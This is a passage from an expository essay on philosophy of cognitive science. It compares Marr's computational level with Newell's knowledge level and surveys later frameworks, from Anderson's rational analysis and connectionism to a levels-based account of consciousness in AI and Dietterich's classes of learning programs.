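Marr had already criticised Newell's earlier work, however. Newell and Simon had modelled human problem-solving with production systems, which are programs made of if–then rules that act on a shared memory. Marr objected that this was "studying a mechanism not a problem", because a production system might reproduce some features of human thought, such as a small short-term memory, without explaining what the task requires. He also disliked their choice of tasks, which included chess, geometry proofs and puzzles in which letters stand for digits, because people do these poorly. He wanted to start with what people do fluently, such as seeing, because he doubted that an ability could be so reliable without a sound underlying method.

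The knowledge level answers part of this complaint because it leaves out mechanisms. Newell also pointed out that he and Simon had devoted a chapter of their 1972 book, *Human Problem Solving*, to analysing the task itself.

But Marr expected more from the theory of a task than Newell did. He wrote that "take the opponent's king" defines the goal of chess without adequately describing the problem of achieving it. At the knowledge level, the goal and the rules are enough to specify a perfect player, because the consequences of every move follow from the rules. Marr conceded in a footnote that exhaustive search is, in principle, a computational theory of chess. He was interested in which pieces of computation people apply to the game, which a knowledge-level description of a perfect player leaves out.

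### A single capacity or a whole agent

Marr's theory of stereo vision covers one human ability. He expected separate modules for stereo, motion and colour, and saw no reason why a single theory should explain them all, since evolution could have added each one when it helped an animal survive. Newell's agent is the complete system, and he and his colleagues describe the whole person at the knowledge level. They argue for theories of the whole architecture and warn psychologists about the risks of studying only "a slice of behavior".

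The contrast has exceptions. Marr's cash register is a whole machine, and Newell allowed engineers to describe a program's modules as small agents. The more important difference is how widely a system can use what it knows. A courier who hears that the trams are on strike can use this fact to plan a delivery, explain why she is late or advise a friend. The stereo system uses the smoothness of surfaces only to match two images.

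### Whose reasons?

Newell proposed one law, the principle of rationality, for every agent. Marr had no such law. In his framework, each capacity needed its own theory, including an account of why the system computes one function and not another.

The two kinds of explanation also differ in whose reasons they give. The courier takes the tram because she knows it will get her there on time. A cash register adds because addition gives a fair bill, but fairness matters to the customers and the shopkeeper, not to the register. Bechtel and Shagrir stress that, for vision, the reason lies outside the system, in how matter behaves and in what an animal needs to see.

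This difference is clearest when something goes wrong. If the courier walks to the tram stop during a strike, her false belief that the trams are running explains the walk. Marr's justifications, however, have to be true. The smoothness of surfaces can explain the success of stereo vision only because most surfaces really are smooth. Marr could explain errors in a snowstorm without attributing any beliefs about snow to the visual system.

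### Where each level runs out

A function gives exactly one output for each input. For example, a cash register that adds prices of 4 and 7 euros must show 11. But the principle of rationality often leaves several actions open, or none, as with the princess and her two doors. If the computational level is a function and the knowledge level is radically incomplete in this way, they can't be the same.

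This argument is sound for the cash register but weaker for Marr's own theories. His two stereo algorithms rely on the same rules but give different answers for some unusual images. His theory of stereo vision consists of a task and some constraints, which don't determine an output for every pair of images.

Marr also thought that some abilities might have no computational theory. His term "Type 1 theory" refers to a clean account of what a system computes and why. A Type 2 theory describes a large set of processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". His example of a problem that needs a Type 2 theory was protein folding. Many forces act on the chain at once, and only a few matter at any moment, but most matter at some moment, so a simplified theory that leaves some out will fail. He suspected that separating a figure from its background also needed a Type 2 theory. He thought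 English grammar might too, although he had used Chomsky's theory of it to explain what a computational theory is.

Newell and Marr both expected their top level of description to be incomplete, but in different ways. Newell expected that the knowledge level could be used to predict only some of an agent's behaviour. She may be easy to predict until two of her goals conflict. Marr expected that some abilities might have no computational theory. Stereo vision has one, but figure–ground separation may not.

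### Levels of a machine and kinds of question

Young and West describe Newell's levels as ontological, meaning they are supposed to exist in the world, and Marr's as epistemological, meaning they are ways of investigating it. They argue that the two schemes are compatible, because a researcher can ask questions like Marr's about each of Newell's levels. In their own example, which uses Newell's program Soar, getting to a goal is the computational problem, searching through possible states is the algorithm, Soar is the architecture, and neural systems are the physical medium.

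The strongest argument against equating the knowledge level with Marr's computational level is that Marr's question about what a system computes and why can be asked at any level of a machine, while the knowledge level is only the top one. In a self-driving delivery van, for example, the route-finder computes a path that meets a deadline, because customers want their parcels on time. The van's adder computes the sum of two binary numbers, because the program needs totals. Both have a computational theory in Marr's sense, since he intended his scheme for any machine that processes information. Yet the adder belongs to Newell's register-transfer level, two levels below the knowledge level.

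The argument doesn't depend on Newell's claim that his levels exist in nature. Someone who regards all levels as convenient descriptions can still see that the adder has a purpose and a function but no goals or beliefs.

### Three examples in both schemes

| Example | As an agent, in Newell's sense | As a computation, in Marr's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Cash register | It "wants" the right total and "knows" the prices, which adds nothing to the rule that it adds them | Addition, because it gives a fair bill |
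| Stereo system | It "wants" the true depths and "knows" that surfaces are mostly smooth | Matching two images under uniqueness and continuity, because of how matter behaves |
| Courier | She wants to be on time and within budget, knows the timetable and fares, and so takes the tram | A choice of route from times, fares and limits, because this gets parcels delivered as her employer requires |

The cash register fits Marr's scheme easily but Newell's poorly. A simple register cannot take in a new fact, such as that one customer has a discount voucher, and use it to find a new way to produce a fair bill.

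The courier is the opposite case. Marr's scheme can handle her choice among three known routes, because the inputs fit in a short table. But she might also respond to a flooded street, a suspicious parcel or a call from her daughter's school. A function that covered all these responses would need nearly everything she knows and wants as input, and the theory would then be hard to distinguish from a knowledge-level description.

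The stereo system is the contested case, because the table's middle column could be either a real explanation or a figure of speech.

### Does the visual system know that surfaces are smooth?

By Newell's official definition, the stereo system can be described at the knowledge level. An observer who ascribes to it the goal of finding depths and the knowledge that surfaces are mostly smooth can predict many of its outputs, including its mistakes in a snowstorm. Marr sometimes described vision in terms of knowledge too. He thought that separating figure from ground requires many kinds of knowledge about images, which reflect the cohesion and continuity of matter and which we acquired through evolution.

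The claim that the *person* knows these things by virtue of her stereo vision system faces a serious objection. Someone who looks at a random-dot stereogram knows that she is looking at two flat pictures, but she still sees a square floating in front of a background. If her visual system's results were part of the same body of knowledge, she would know both that the pattern is flat and that it isn't, and under logical closure she would then know everything. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued in 1978 that such states are not beliefs, because they are cut off from most of a person's other reasoning and she has no conscious access to them.

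An observer could avoid the contradiction by treating the visual system as a separate small agent, as Newell allowed for the modules of a program. But the small agent can't learn from the large one that the pictures are flat, and it can't use the smoothness of surfaces for any other purpose, so it is an agent only in a minimal sense.

The opposite view, that the system knows nothing and merely works because surfaces are smooth, also leaves something out, because Marr and Poggio's 1976 network has an assumption of smoothness built into it. Neighbouring cells with the same disparity support one another through connections, and if an engineer removed these, the network would stop filling in the gaps between dots. An engineer could also rewire it to favour sharply slanted surfaces while the surfaces in the world stayed the same, so the built-in assumption can be false. Stereo vision also works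 only because air is transparent, but no part of the network corresponds to that fact.

It seems best to say that the process uses the information that surfaces are mostly smooth, but that the system is not an agent that knows this. Saying only that the process works because surfaces are mostly smooth would be too weak.

### Peacocke's level 1.5

In *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke (1986) proposed a level for this kind of claim. He called it level 1.5 because it lies between Marr's level 1, the computational level, and his level 2, the algorithmic level. A description at level 1.5 identifies the information that a process draws on, without specifying the steps by which it does so.

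A 1981 example from the philosopher Gareth Evans shows why someone might want such a level. A tiny language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences such as "Anna runs". One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has learned the meanings of the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Both give every sentence the same meaning, so they compute the same function. But they draw on different information, and forgetting can reveal the difference. If the second speaker forgets what "Anna" means, she loses ten sentences at once, while the first could lose just one.

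Level 1.5 does not specify the algorithm. Two speakers who both rely on word meanings could have the same level 1.5 description even if one looks up the name first and the other looks up the predicate first.

Level 1.5 also clarifies Marr's remark that only the algorithm changed between his two theories of stereo vision. The two algorithms share a description at level 1.5, since both draw on uniqueness and continuity.

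Peacocke's level also differs from the knowledge level. Newell ascribed knowledge to an agent by what that knowledge allows the agent to do, however the agent arrives at it. Evans's two speakers would use the hundred sentences in the same way, so an observer could ascribe the same knowledge of those sentences to both, whereas Peacocke's level distinguishes between the speakers. Peacocke's level also does not require goals or a principle of rationality, so it suits parts of a mind better than whole agents.

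Marr introduced continuity as a fact about the world that justifies a computation. The claim that a particular brain uses that fact goes further and needs evidence about the brain. This is a reply to a defender of Marr who might say that level 1.5 is unnecessary because his computational level already included the constraints.

### Anderson's rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson came closer to merging the two top levels. In his 1990 book *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, he presented Newell's knowledge level and Marr's computational level as counterparts of his own "rational level". He thought the name "computational level" was misleading because the level concerns the goals of a computation more than the computation itself.

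Anderson assumed that human thinking is well adapted to its surroundings, and he turned this assumption into a procedure, which he called rational analysis:

1. State the goals of the cognitive system.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which it is adapted.
3. Make as few assumptions as possible about its computational limits.
4. Work out the best behaviour, given the first three steps.
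5. Compare this with what people do.
6. If the predictions fail, revise the analysis and repeat.

His analysis of memory, for example, assumes that the goal of memory is to supply facts that are useful now. Let *p* be the probability that a fact is needed, *G* the gain from having it when needed, and *C* the cost of looking it up. The best policy is to try facts in order of *p*, highest first, and stop when *pG* falls below *C*.

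The next step is to find out how *p* depends on past use, which Anderson and Lael Schooler did in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991). They examined words in *New York Times* headlines, words that adults spoke to children, and the people who emailed Anderson. In all three, an item was more likely to turn up again if it had appeared often or recently. The odds fell roughly as a power function of the delay, so each doubling of the delay multiplied them by about the same factor.

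The following table uses invented figures, with a factor of 0.6, a gain of 20 and a cost of 1:

| Days since last use | Odds of need | Probability of need (*p*) | Expected gain (*pG*) | Worth looking up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 3.3 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 2.1 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.8 | No |

The odds fall quickly at first and then more slowly. Human forgetting follows a similar curve, known to psychologists since the nineteenth century. On Anderson's account, memory makes facts less available about as fast as they stop being useful, so forgetting is not simply a defect.

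The result is impressive because the headlines provide evidence about the environment that is independent of memory experiments. It doesn't prove that memory is optimal, though. Anderson was free to choose the goal and the costs, and his last step lets an analyst revise the analysis whenever a prediction fails, so enough revisions could make almost any behaviour look rational.

Rational analysis takes a goal and a principle of rationality from the same tradition as Newell, but the result looks more like one of Marr's theories. It concerns a single capacity, and it justifies a function by facts about the environment. People don't need to know these facts themselves. For example, they can forget at the right rate without knowing how often words recur in headlines. Anderson added the requirement that the function be optimal. Newell's principle doesn't define a best action, and Marr asked for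 a computation that suits the task.

Many researchers now follow Anderson's interpretation of Marr. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines the computational level as the problem a system solves together with its ideal solution. This definition builds a standard of rationality into the computational level, so it looks more like Newell's knowledge level than it did in 1982.

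### Including the cost of thinking

Anderson kept assumptions about computational limits to a minimum. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths put these limits at the centre in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They start from the problem a system solves, consider a range of algorithms the mind might run, and assign each a cost in time and effort. They then look for the algorithm with the best balance:

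net value = expected benefit of the resulting action − expected cost of the thinking

Suppose a traveller can compare routes before setting out, and each comparison takes time worth 1 euro to her. One comparison saves 5 euros on average, two save 8, three save 9.50 and four save 10. Her net savings are 5 − 1 = 4, 8 − 2 = 6, 9.50 − 3 = 6.50 and 10 − 4 = 6 euros. She should stop after three comparisons, although she would probably find a slightly better route with a fourth.

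Newell would treat her failure to find the better route as a departure from the knowledge level, which an observer has to explain at the symbol level, whereas resource-rational analysis treats it as part of the optimum. Resource-rational analysis can therefore predict some mistakes that Newell's principle can't. Ku and colleagues explain that it uses people's deviations from the ideal solution to identify the algorithms they may be using.

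The drawback is that the analysis must now include the mechanism. An observer who wants to predict when the traveller will stop has to know how much effort her thinking takes, and this depends on the algorithms available to her. The method therefore joins Marr's top two levels and gives up what Newell most wanted from the knowledge level, prediction from information outside the agent. The method can also be abused, because a researcher can explain any mistake by supposing that avoiding it would have taken too much effort. Estimates of effort therefore need independent evidence, for instance from how long people take over similar steps in other tasks.

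### Can knowledge guide the design of mechanisms?

If the top level is a specification, it should help researchers find the mechanism. Soon after Newell's address, the philosopher David Kirsh examined whether it does in his Oxford thesis, *Representation and Rationality* (1983). He describes a two-step programme for cognitive science. Researchers first treat a system as a rational being and work out what it must know to perform a task, then infer what sort of control system could have that knowledge.

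Kirsh uses Newell's phrase "the knowledge level" for the first step, and he includes Marr in the chapter on how to carry out that step. He therefore treats Marr's work on vision as relevant to the knowledge level in one of the earliest philosophical studies of it.

Kirsh defends the programme with qualifications. He rejects the idea that knowledge is only something an observer attributes to a system, and argues that states of knowledge can be as "robust" as anything in science. He also rejects the simplest account of how knowledge relates to mechanism, which he finds in Chomsky. On that account, each piece of knowledge corresponds to a sentence in an inner language of the brain, so a list of what someone knows is nearly a list of the mechanism's parts. Kirsh replies that an inner sentence is only one of many ways a system can use the same knowledge. Knowledge limits the possible mechanisms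 but does not correspond to them item by item.

Kirsh argues that any well-defined task severely restricts the ways of accomplishing it, and that finding these restrictions is perhaps the central job of research at the knowledge level. In stereo vision, for example, two rows of dots don't determine their own matches, so any successful mechanism needs extra information, which uniqueness and continuity can supply. A designer can learn from this what to build in, but not whether to build a cooperative network or a system that works from coarse filters to fine ones.

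Kirsh expects the method to fail for tasks without clear boundaries. His example is deliberation, in which a person decides what to do, unlike vision or muscle coordination. Almost anything might become relevant to a decision, so nobody can list the knowledge that deliberation requires. Newell emphasizes this kind of thinking, and the courier deciding how to travel is a typical agent at his knowledge level. But it is also the kind of thinking for which Kirsh has least hope that studying knowledge will reveal the mechanism.

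The two positions are compatible, because predicting someone is easier than designing her. A dispatcher who hears about a flooded street can guess what the courier will do, since he can see for himself that the flood matters. An engineer building a courier has to supply a mechanism that notices such things, and the dispatcher's prediction doesn't show how to do that. Kirsh later returned to the question in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, a survey of the field's disputed assumptions. The first it lists is that the core of AI "should begin with knowledge level theories".

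## How symbols, algorithms and hardware line up

Below the top level, Newell and Marr both describe how a system works and what physical parts it has. Researchers often match the two schemes level by level, along with the later schemes in Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* (1984) and Anderson's 1990 book that introduced rational analysis.

| | Marr | Newell | Pylyshyn | Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
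| What the system achieves | Computational | Knowledge | Semantic | Rational |
| How it proceeds | Algorithmic | Symbol | Symbolic | Algorithm |
| What supplies the basic steps | (none) | Register transfer | Functional architecture | Implementation |
| What the physical parts are | Implementational | Logic circuits, electrical circuits, devices | Biological or physical | Biological |

The first row contains the top levels. Pylyshyn's semantic level explains behaviour by what a person's mental states are about, such as the help a witness to an accident expects. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) matches this level to Marr's computational level.

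The schemes agree most closely in the second row, which covers representations and the processes that use them. These make up Marr's algorithmic level. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* quotes a 1989 passage in which Newell described the symbol level similarly, as data structures with symbolic operations on them, guided by "plans, programs, procedures, or methods".

The third row covers the machinery that supplies a program's basic steps. In a computer, Newell assigned this job to the register-transfer system. Pylyshyn's functional architecture lies between his symbolic and biological levels, but he did not count it as a separate level. Anderson's implementation level covers how long the steps take and how reliable they are. Marr's final scheme has no corresponding level.

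Varma matches Marr's implementational level only to Newell's device level, which leaves out the logic circuits and electrical circuits above it. Marr's level covers how a system is physically realised, and for a computer that includes everything from registers down to transistors.

### One procedure or a medium for many

An algorithm in Marr's sense is a particular procedure for a particular task, whereas Newell's symbol level is a general-purpose medium in which a programmer can write any procedure. For example, the computer in a delivery van can use different algorithms to sort addresses, search for a route and check the spelling of a street name, and all of them run at the same symbol level.

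A system can also follow an algorithm without having a symbol level. A basic pocket calculator adds column by column but isn't a physical symbol system. Marr and Poggio's 1976 stereo network is another example. If engineers build it as a chip, its cells only switch on and off in response to their neighbours, and nothing in the chip creates, copies or interprets an expression. If a programmer simulates the network on an ordinary computer, the program stores each cell's value as a symbol. Both follow the same algorithm, but only the ordinary computer has a symbol level.

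This difference affects what counts as evidence for Newell and Simon's hypothesis that intelligence requires a physical symbol system. Showing that the brain follows algorithms would not support the hypothesis, since very simple devices follow algorithms too.

### Where a programming language belongs

Pineda matches the symbol level to Marr's algorithmic level because both contain the procedures that compute a function. But he puts the programming language and the particular computer at Marr's bottom level, because the algorithm doesn't depend on either. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) do the same in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. Their examples of implementing a sorting algorithm are Python code on a MacBook, C++ code on a PC, and a person sorting index cards by hand.

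Newell put programming languages at the symbol level, since translating a Python program into machine instructions doesn't change the medium.

These placements conflict only if Marr's bottom level has to be physical. Someone who wants to know how a program sorts addresses can ignore the programming language, so the language counts as implementation. Someone who wants to know why the Python version is slower has to study the procedures Python uses to carry out each line. The boundary between Marr's lower two levels therefore depends on the question, while Newell's boundary between symbols and registers is fixed.

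### Layers and questions

McClamrock argues that Marr's levels combine a change of grain, from larger parts to smaller ones, with a change of context, from a part's role in a larger system to the part considered on its own. For example, an air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Calling it a valve leaves out this context without dividing it into smaller parts. Similarly, the same instruction to store a number may set the carry digit of a sum at one point in a program and add a letter to a line of text at another.

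When Marr moves from addition to a procedure for adding numerals, he breaks addition into smaller steps and, at the same time, switches from describing numbers to describing the marks that stand for them.

If Marr's scheme were a count of a system's layers, it would imply that no brain or computer can have several layers of procedure, one inside another. McClamrock thinks this is probably false of brains, and it is plainly false of computers. The following table describes an imaginary delivery program:

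| Layer | What it does for the layer above | How it works | What carries out its basic steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery planner | Gets parcels to customers on time | Visits addresses in order of deadline | Sorting routine |
| Sorting routine | Puts deadlines in order | Compares neighbouring items, swaps any in the wrong order, and repeats | Machine instructions |
| Machine instructions | Compare two numbers | Load both, subtract one from the other, and check the sign | Registers and an adder |
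| Registers and adder | Subtract | Work through the columns of bits | Logic gates |

The sorting routine implements the planner, but it also has its own algorithm. McClamrock therefore keeps Marr's three kinds of question but gives up three fixed levels. A researcher can ask how any layer works, what its parts contribute to the larger system, and what carries out its basic steps. Researchers have to investigate a particular system to find out how many layers it has.

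In 1990, the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Terrence Sejnowski raised a related objection, that Marr's levels fit poorly with the many sizes of structure in the brain. In LibreTexts' *Levelling the Field*, the psychologist Michael Dawson replies, much as Young and West would, that Marr's questions can be asked about structures of every size. This reply works only if researchers accept McClamrock's revision, because the implementation of a middle layer is not the lowest level.

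McClamrock's revision also changes the question asked at Marr's top level. McClamrock asks what a part contributes to the "larger system", whereas Marr's explanation of stereo vision depended on properties of surfaces and light. The revision can keep that explanation only if the larger system includes the animal's surroundings.

### The missing architecture

Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that Marr's three levels leave out computational architecture, the organised set of components that makes it possible to run an algorithm. In an ordinary computer, this architecture includes the processor and memory. Microchips are the hardware that realises these components, but they can't run an algorithm unless they are organised in this way.

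Marr's four-level scheme of 1976 included a level of "mechanisms", such as adders and memories, which Piccinini identifies with architecture. Poggio told Piccinini that Marr dropped this level to keep the framework simple, since a brain has only one implementation, which researchers have to study anyway to learn the architecture. Three levels also matched a scheme that Poggio had published with Reichardt.

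The reason makes sense for research on a single brain area, but it leaves out a question that psychologists often ask. Dawson, who also adds an architectural level, uses human memory as an example. Psychologists divided memory into a small short-term store and a much larger long-term one, which is part of an account of the algorithm. They also wanted to know what form the stored items take. In 1964 Richard Conrad found that people recalling letters tend to confuse those that sound alike, which suggested that short-term memory uses a code based on sound. This result concerns the architecture, and Conrad obtained it without examining a brain. Evidence about the implementation came from Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form many kinds of lasting memory after a surgeon removed his hippocampus to treat epilepsy.

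Pylyshyn's functional architecture consists of the mind's fixed basic operations and resources. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared a mind's architecture to the contents of a computer's user manual. The manual lists what the machine can do in a single step, and the user combines these steps into programs.

### Telling the architecture from the program

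Psychologists can't directly see which operations are built into the mind, so they need indirect tests, such as measuring how long a task takes. Suppose one machine has multiplication built in, while another multiplies by repeated addition. The second machine needs three additions to multiply 7 by 3 and thirty to multiply 7 by 30. If a machine takes about ten times as long on the second problem, multiplication is probably part of its program and not its architecture. Patterns of error and the intermediate steps that people report when they think aloud provide similar clues.

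Pylyshyn's own test was whether a person's goals and beliefs can change a process. He called a process that they can't change "cognitively impenetrable", and a fixed architecture should have this property. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, a line with arrowheads at its ends looks shorter than an equal line with the arrowheads reversed, even to someone who has measured both.

Pylyshyn applied the test to mental images. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues had asked people to memorise a map of an island, picture it, and scan from one place to another. Scanning took longer when the places were farther apart, which suggested that images have a built-in spatial layout. Pylyshyn replied that people know scanning a real map takes time, so they imagine it taking time. When he asked people to judge the direction from one imagined place to another, distance no longer affected how long they took.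 He concluded that the delay came from people's understanding of the task, not from the architecture.

Pylyshyn's test is better at excluding processes from the architecture than at including them, because a procedure with several steps passes as easily as a single basic operation if a person's beliefs can't affect it. For example, someone who knows that a random-dot stereogram is flat still sees depth in it, so stereo vision is impenetrable to that belief. Yet Marr and Poggio's 1979 theory describes stereo vision as a five-step procedure.

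Timing alone may not be enough to identify a system's mechanism. Varma cites mathematical results, including one Anderson published in 1978, showing that models with very different mechanisms can predict identical behaviour. For example, a system that searches a list one item at a time slows down as the list grows, but so does one that searches all the items at once and has to divide a fixed amount of effort among them.

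*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* makes the broader objection that processing times and verbal reports can't favour one computational model over another unless each kind of state in the model corresponds to a particular kind of brain state. Timing experiments do assume that the same basic step takes about the same time whenever it occurs, which would be surprising if the brain carried it out in a new way each time. But the requirement seems too strong, because two different brain processes could take equally long and the timing evidence would still be sound. Psychologists need some reason to think that the times are stable, and studying the brain is one way to get it.

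### Are neural networks algorithms or implementations?

A connectionist network consists of many simple units, each with a numerical level of activation. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives from another unit by the strength, or weight, of the connection, adds up the results, and sets its own activation based on the total. Such networks can learn by adjusting their weights.

In 1985 James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a model that spreads each memory over many connections instead of storing it in one place. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent accepted that memory probably works this way. But he argued that how memories are stored is a question about Marr's implementational level, whereas psychology deals with the computational level, so psychological experiments had no bearing on it.

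Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, answered that Broadbent had overlooked Marr's middle level, the algorithmic one. Psychologists measure how quickly people solve problems, which problems they find hard, and how they cope with noise, all of which are facts about algorithms. Broadbent had also argued that a system with separately stored memories can compute anything that a distributed one can. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that this makes the two equivalent only at the computational level. Two sorting methods, for example, can produce the same list of 1,000 names at very different speeds. Comparing every possible pair takes 499,500 comparisons, while repeatedly merging short sorted lists into longer ones takes about 10,000, so an experimenter could easily tell the methods apart by timing them.

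Rumelhart and McClelland's network model competed with John Morton's logogen model, in which each word has its own detector, called a logogen, that collects evidence until it reaches a threshold. Some colleagues suggested that the logogen model is like a program in Pascal, a high-level programming language, and the network like the low-level code that a compiler produces from it. Rumelhart and McClelland thought the comparison misleading. The two descriptions of a compiled program match exactly because a compiler made one from the other, but nothing similar guarantees a match between theories of the mind. They preferred to compare the logogen model to Newton's mechanics and the network to quantum theory. Newton's laws are simpler and usually accurate enough, but they fail in some conditions, and only quantum theory explains when. A psychologist who uses the logogen model has to decide whether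 a word has one detector or three. In the network, something like a detector emerges from many connections, so the network can contain the equivalent of half a logogen.

McClamrock sees no point in arguing about which model is at the algorithmic level, since the network could be an algorithm and also implement a higher-level one. This settles the question of labels but leaves open whether the higher-level description of a network is exact, like a Pascal program, or approximate, like Newton's mechanics.

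Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that descriptions at the "conceptual level" are approximate for intuition and skill. These descriptions use the concepts people consciously think with, such as the words "go" and "went". Rumelhart and McClelland's network for forming past tenses instead represents each word as a pattern over many small features of sound. No single unit stands for "go", and the network's exact laws apply to its units. Smolensky called the level of the units subconceptual and hypothesised that only this level allows a complete and precise account of intuition. He expected the conceptual description to be accurate as well when a beginner consciously follows instructions.

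Smolensky also denied that his units were neurons. A unit has no position in space and sends a continuous value, while a neuron's position matters and it often signals in separate pulses. He therefore placed the subconceptual level between the neural and conceptual levels. He rejected the idea that networks are "merely implementations" of symbolic programs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a cognitive level is any level at which a system's states represent the world. Connectionists say what their units or patterns represent, so their models are theories of cognition and rivals to symbolic ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that they are worse theories because their representations have no meaningful parts. In a symbolic machine, the expression "A and B" contains "A", and a single rule that turns "P and Q" into "P" works for every such expression. In the simple network they used as a contrast,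 the node for "A and B" just activates the node for "A".

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that human abilities require mental representations with meaningful parts. Anyone who can think that the van is following the tram can also think that the tram is following the van. We should expect this if both thoughts combine the same parts, but if each thought had its own node, a person could have one without the other.

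Connectionists could avoid the problem by presenting networks as a theory of how the brain implements symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to that, but it would leave symbolic psychology unchanged. They pointed out that the VAX, a widely used computer of the time, is also a network of parts that respond when signals reach a threshold, yet nobody concludes that its programs don't manipulate symbols.

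This argument is strong against a network with one node per thought, but much weaker against a network whose patterns of activity have structure. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

Later researchers have again changed which of Marr's levels they assign to symbols and networks. Pineda describes Fodor and Pylyshyn's compromise as putting symbols at Marr's top level and networks at the algorithmic level, although Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves treated symbol processing as the algorithm. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) defends a similar arrangement. It argues that modern networks, including language models, show much of the behaviour that once seemed to require symbolic algorithms.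 Symbols may still be the right way to state the problem that people solve, with networks as a very good approximation to the solution. This position gives up the claim that mattered most to Fodor and Pylyshyn, that symbols are part of the machinery.

Piccinini argues that Fodor's original theory is false because it requires digital symbols and the brain has the wrong architecture for them, since neural computation is not digital. This argument makes evidence about neurons relevant to psychology, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had largely denied. But continuous parts can make up a digital machine, as transistors do in a logic gate, so Piccinini's case depends on showing that larger assemblies of neurons don't work digitally either.

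### Dividing the implementational level

Whether a network counts as an algorithm matters less to someone who thinks the physical details are more important, which is a common view about consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues, a group of 14 researchers including several from Google DeepMind, extend Marr's scheme to organise the disagreement over whether AI systems could be conscious. They ask which features of a system's organisation go with conscious experience, and set aside why it exists at all.

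Each level can be treated as a coarser description of the system than the level below, leaving out some details. For any theory of consciousness, the "critical level" is the coarsest description that still includes everything consciousness depends on. According to computational functionalism, this is the algorithmic level, so a program that follows the same algorithm as a conscious brain is conscious too. Theories that make consciousness depend on more than the algorithm must put the critical level lower.

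In Marr's scheme, there is only one lower level, and very different theories end up there together. Chandaria and colleagues divide it into three:

- **Intrinsic causal structure** is the way a system's physical parts affect one another. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed, makes consciousness depend on this. A computer that simulates a brain may follow the same steps, although the parts of its processor affect one another quite differently from neurons.
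- **Organismic functions** are the activities of a living body. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, one of the 14, ties consciousness to the brain's regulation of the body that keeps it alive.
- **Coupling with the environment** is the continuous interaction between an organism and its surroundings. Enactivists such as Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson hold that the mind depends on it.

Above these, the framework has a behavioural level, which corresponds to Marr's computational level, and a "computational functional" level, which corresponds to his algorithmic level. It separately treats theories that require a particular material or physical process as limits on what can realise a given level.

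Splitting the implementational level matters because these theories would require an engineer to build different things. A chip with the same causal structure as a brain might satisfy a supporter of integrated information theory, but not someone who thinks that consciousness requires a living body. With a single implementational level, both could say only that the hardware matters.

The framework also expresses disagreements about levels as numbers. Suppose a program exactly copies a brain's behaviour and algorithm, but runs on an ordinary computer and has no body. Two people agree that it has everything needed at the top two levels and nothing needed at the other three. In a simplified version of the calculation, each person's probability that the program is conscious equals her probability that the critical level is one of the top two. If one person gives these levels 0.1 and 0.5 and the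 other gives them 0.05 and 0.15, their estimates are 0.6 and 0.2. More facts about the program would not bring these estimates together, because the two people already agree on those facts. In the paper's examples, the estimates for current language models run from below 0.01 to about 0.8, a range that Chandaria and colleagues present as a measure of how much the assumptions matter.

Like many other readings of Marr, the new framework reduces his top level to what a system computes and leaves out why it computes it. For Marr, the why depended on the environment. The new framework instead includes the environment at the bottom level, as part of the physical system on which consciousness may depend.

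McClamrock's distinction also applies to the three new levels. Moving from a brain's causal structure to the whole organism, and then to the organism in its surroundings, adds context but doesn't necessarily describe anything in smaller parts, so it is doubtful that these are successively finer descriptions of one system. Chandaria and colleagues include a level if some serious theory puts the basis of consciousness there and the level above can't express what that theory requires. They don't claim that nature has exactly five levels, and they allow others to add more.

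## How well the levels fit learning programs, Soar and language models

Newell and Marr mostly discussed systems whose workings stay the same. A program that learns is harder to describe because its knowledge can change. Programmers wrote the early learning programs line by line and could read how the programs stored what they learned, but nobody writes the procedures that a language model acquires in training.

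### What counts as learning at the knowledge level

Dietterich used the knowledge level to sort learning programs, first in 1986 and then in a rewritten version with clearer definitions. In the later version, a system is predictable at the knowledge level if an observer can predict its behaviour with the principle of rationality. It learns at the knowledge level if what it could work out with unlimited time and memory changes. The two definitions give three classes:

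| Class | Example | Predictable at the knowledge level? | Learns at the knowledge level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol-level learning | Safe-to-stack | Yes | No |
| Determined knowledge-level learning | Prolog | Yes | Yes |
| Non-determined knowledge-level learning | ID3 | No | Yes |

The safe-to-stack program decides whether one object can safely stand on another. It starts with a general theory from which it can prove the answer for any two objects, but the proofs are slow. Suppose a trainer shows it an object with a volume of 3 and a density of 2 that can safely stand on one with a volume of 5 and a density of 4. The program proves that this is safe and turns the proof into a shortcut, which says that x can safely stand on y if x's volume times its density is less than y's (here, 6 is less than 20). From then on, it needs only two multiplications and a comparison.

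The program is now much faster, but given enough time it would have reached the same answers before the lesson. It used the example only to identify which proof was worth keeping. By Dietterich's definition, it has therefore learned nothing at the knowledge level. Neither has a program that computes for a month without any input and finally solves a hard puzzle, though most people would say that it had learned the solution. But the definition gives programmers a clear standard. A change meant only to speed up a program is correct if it leaves all the answers the same.

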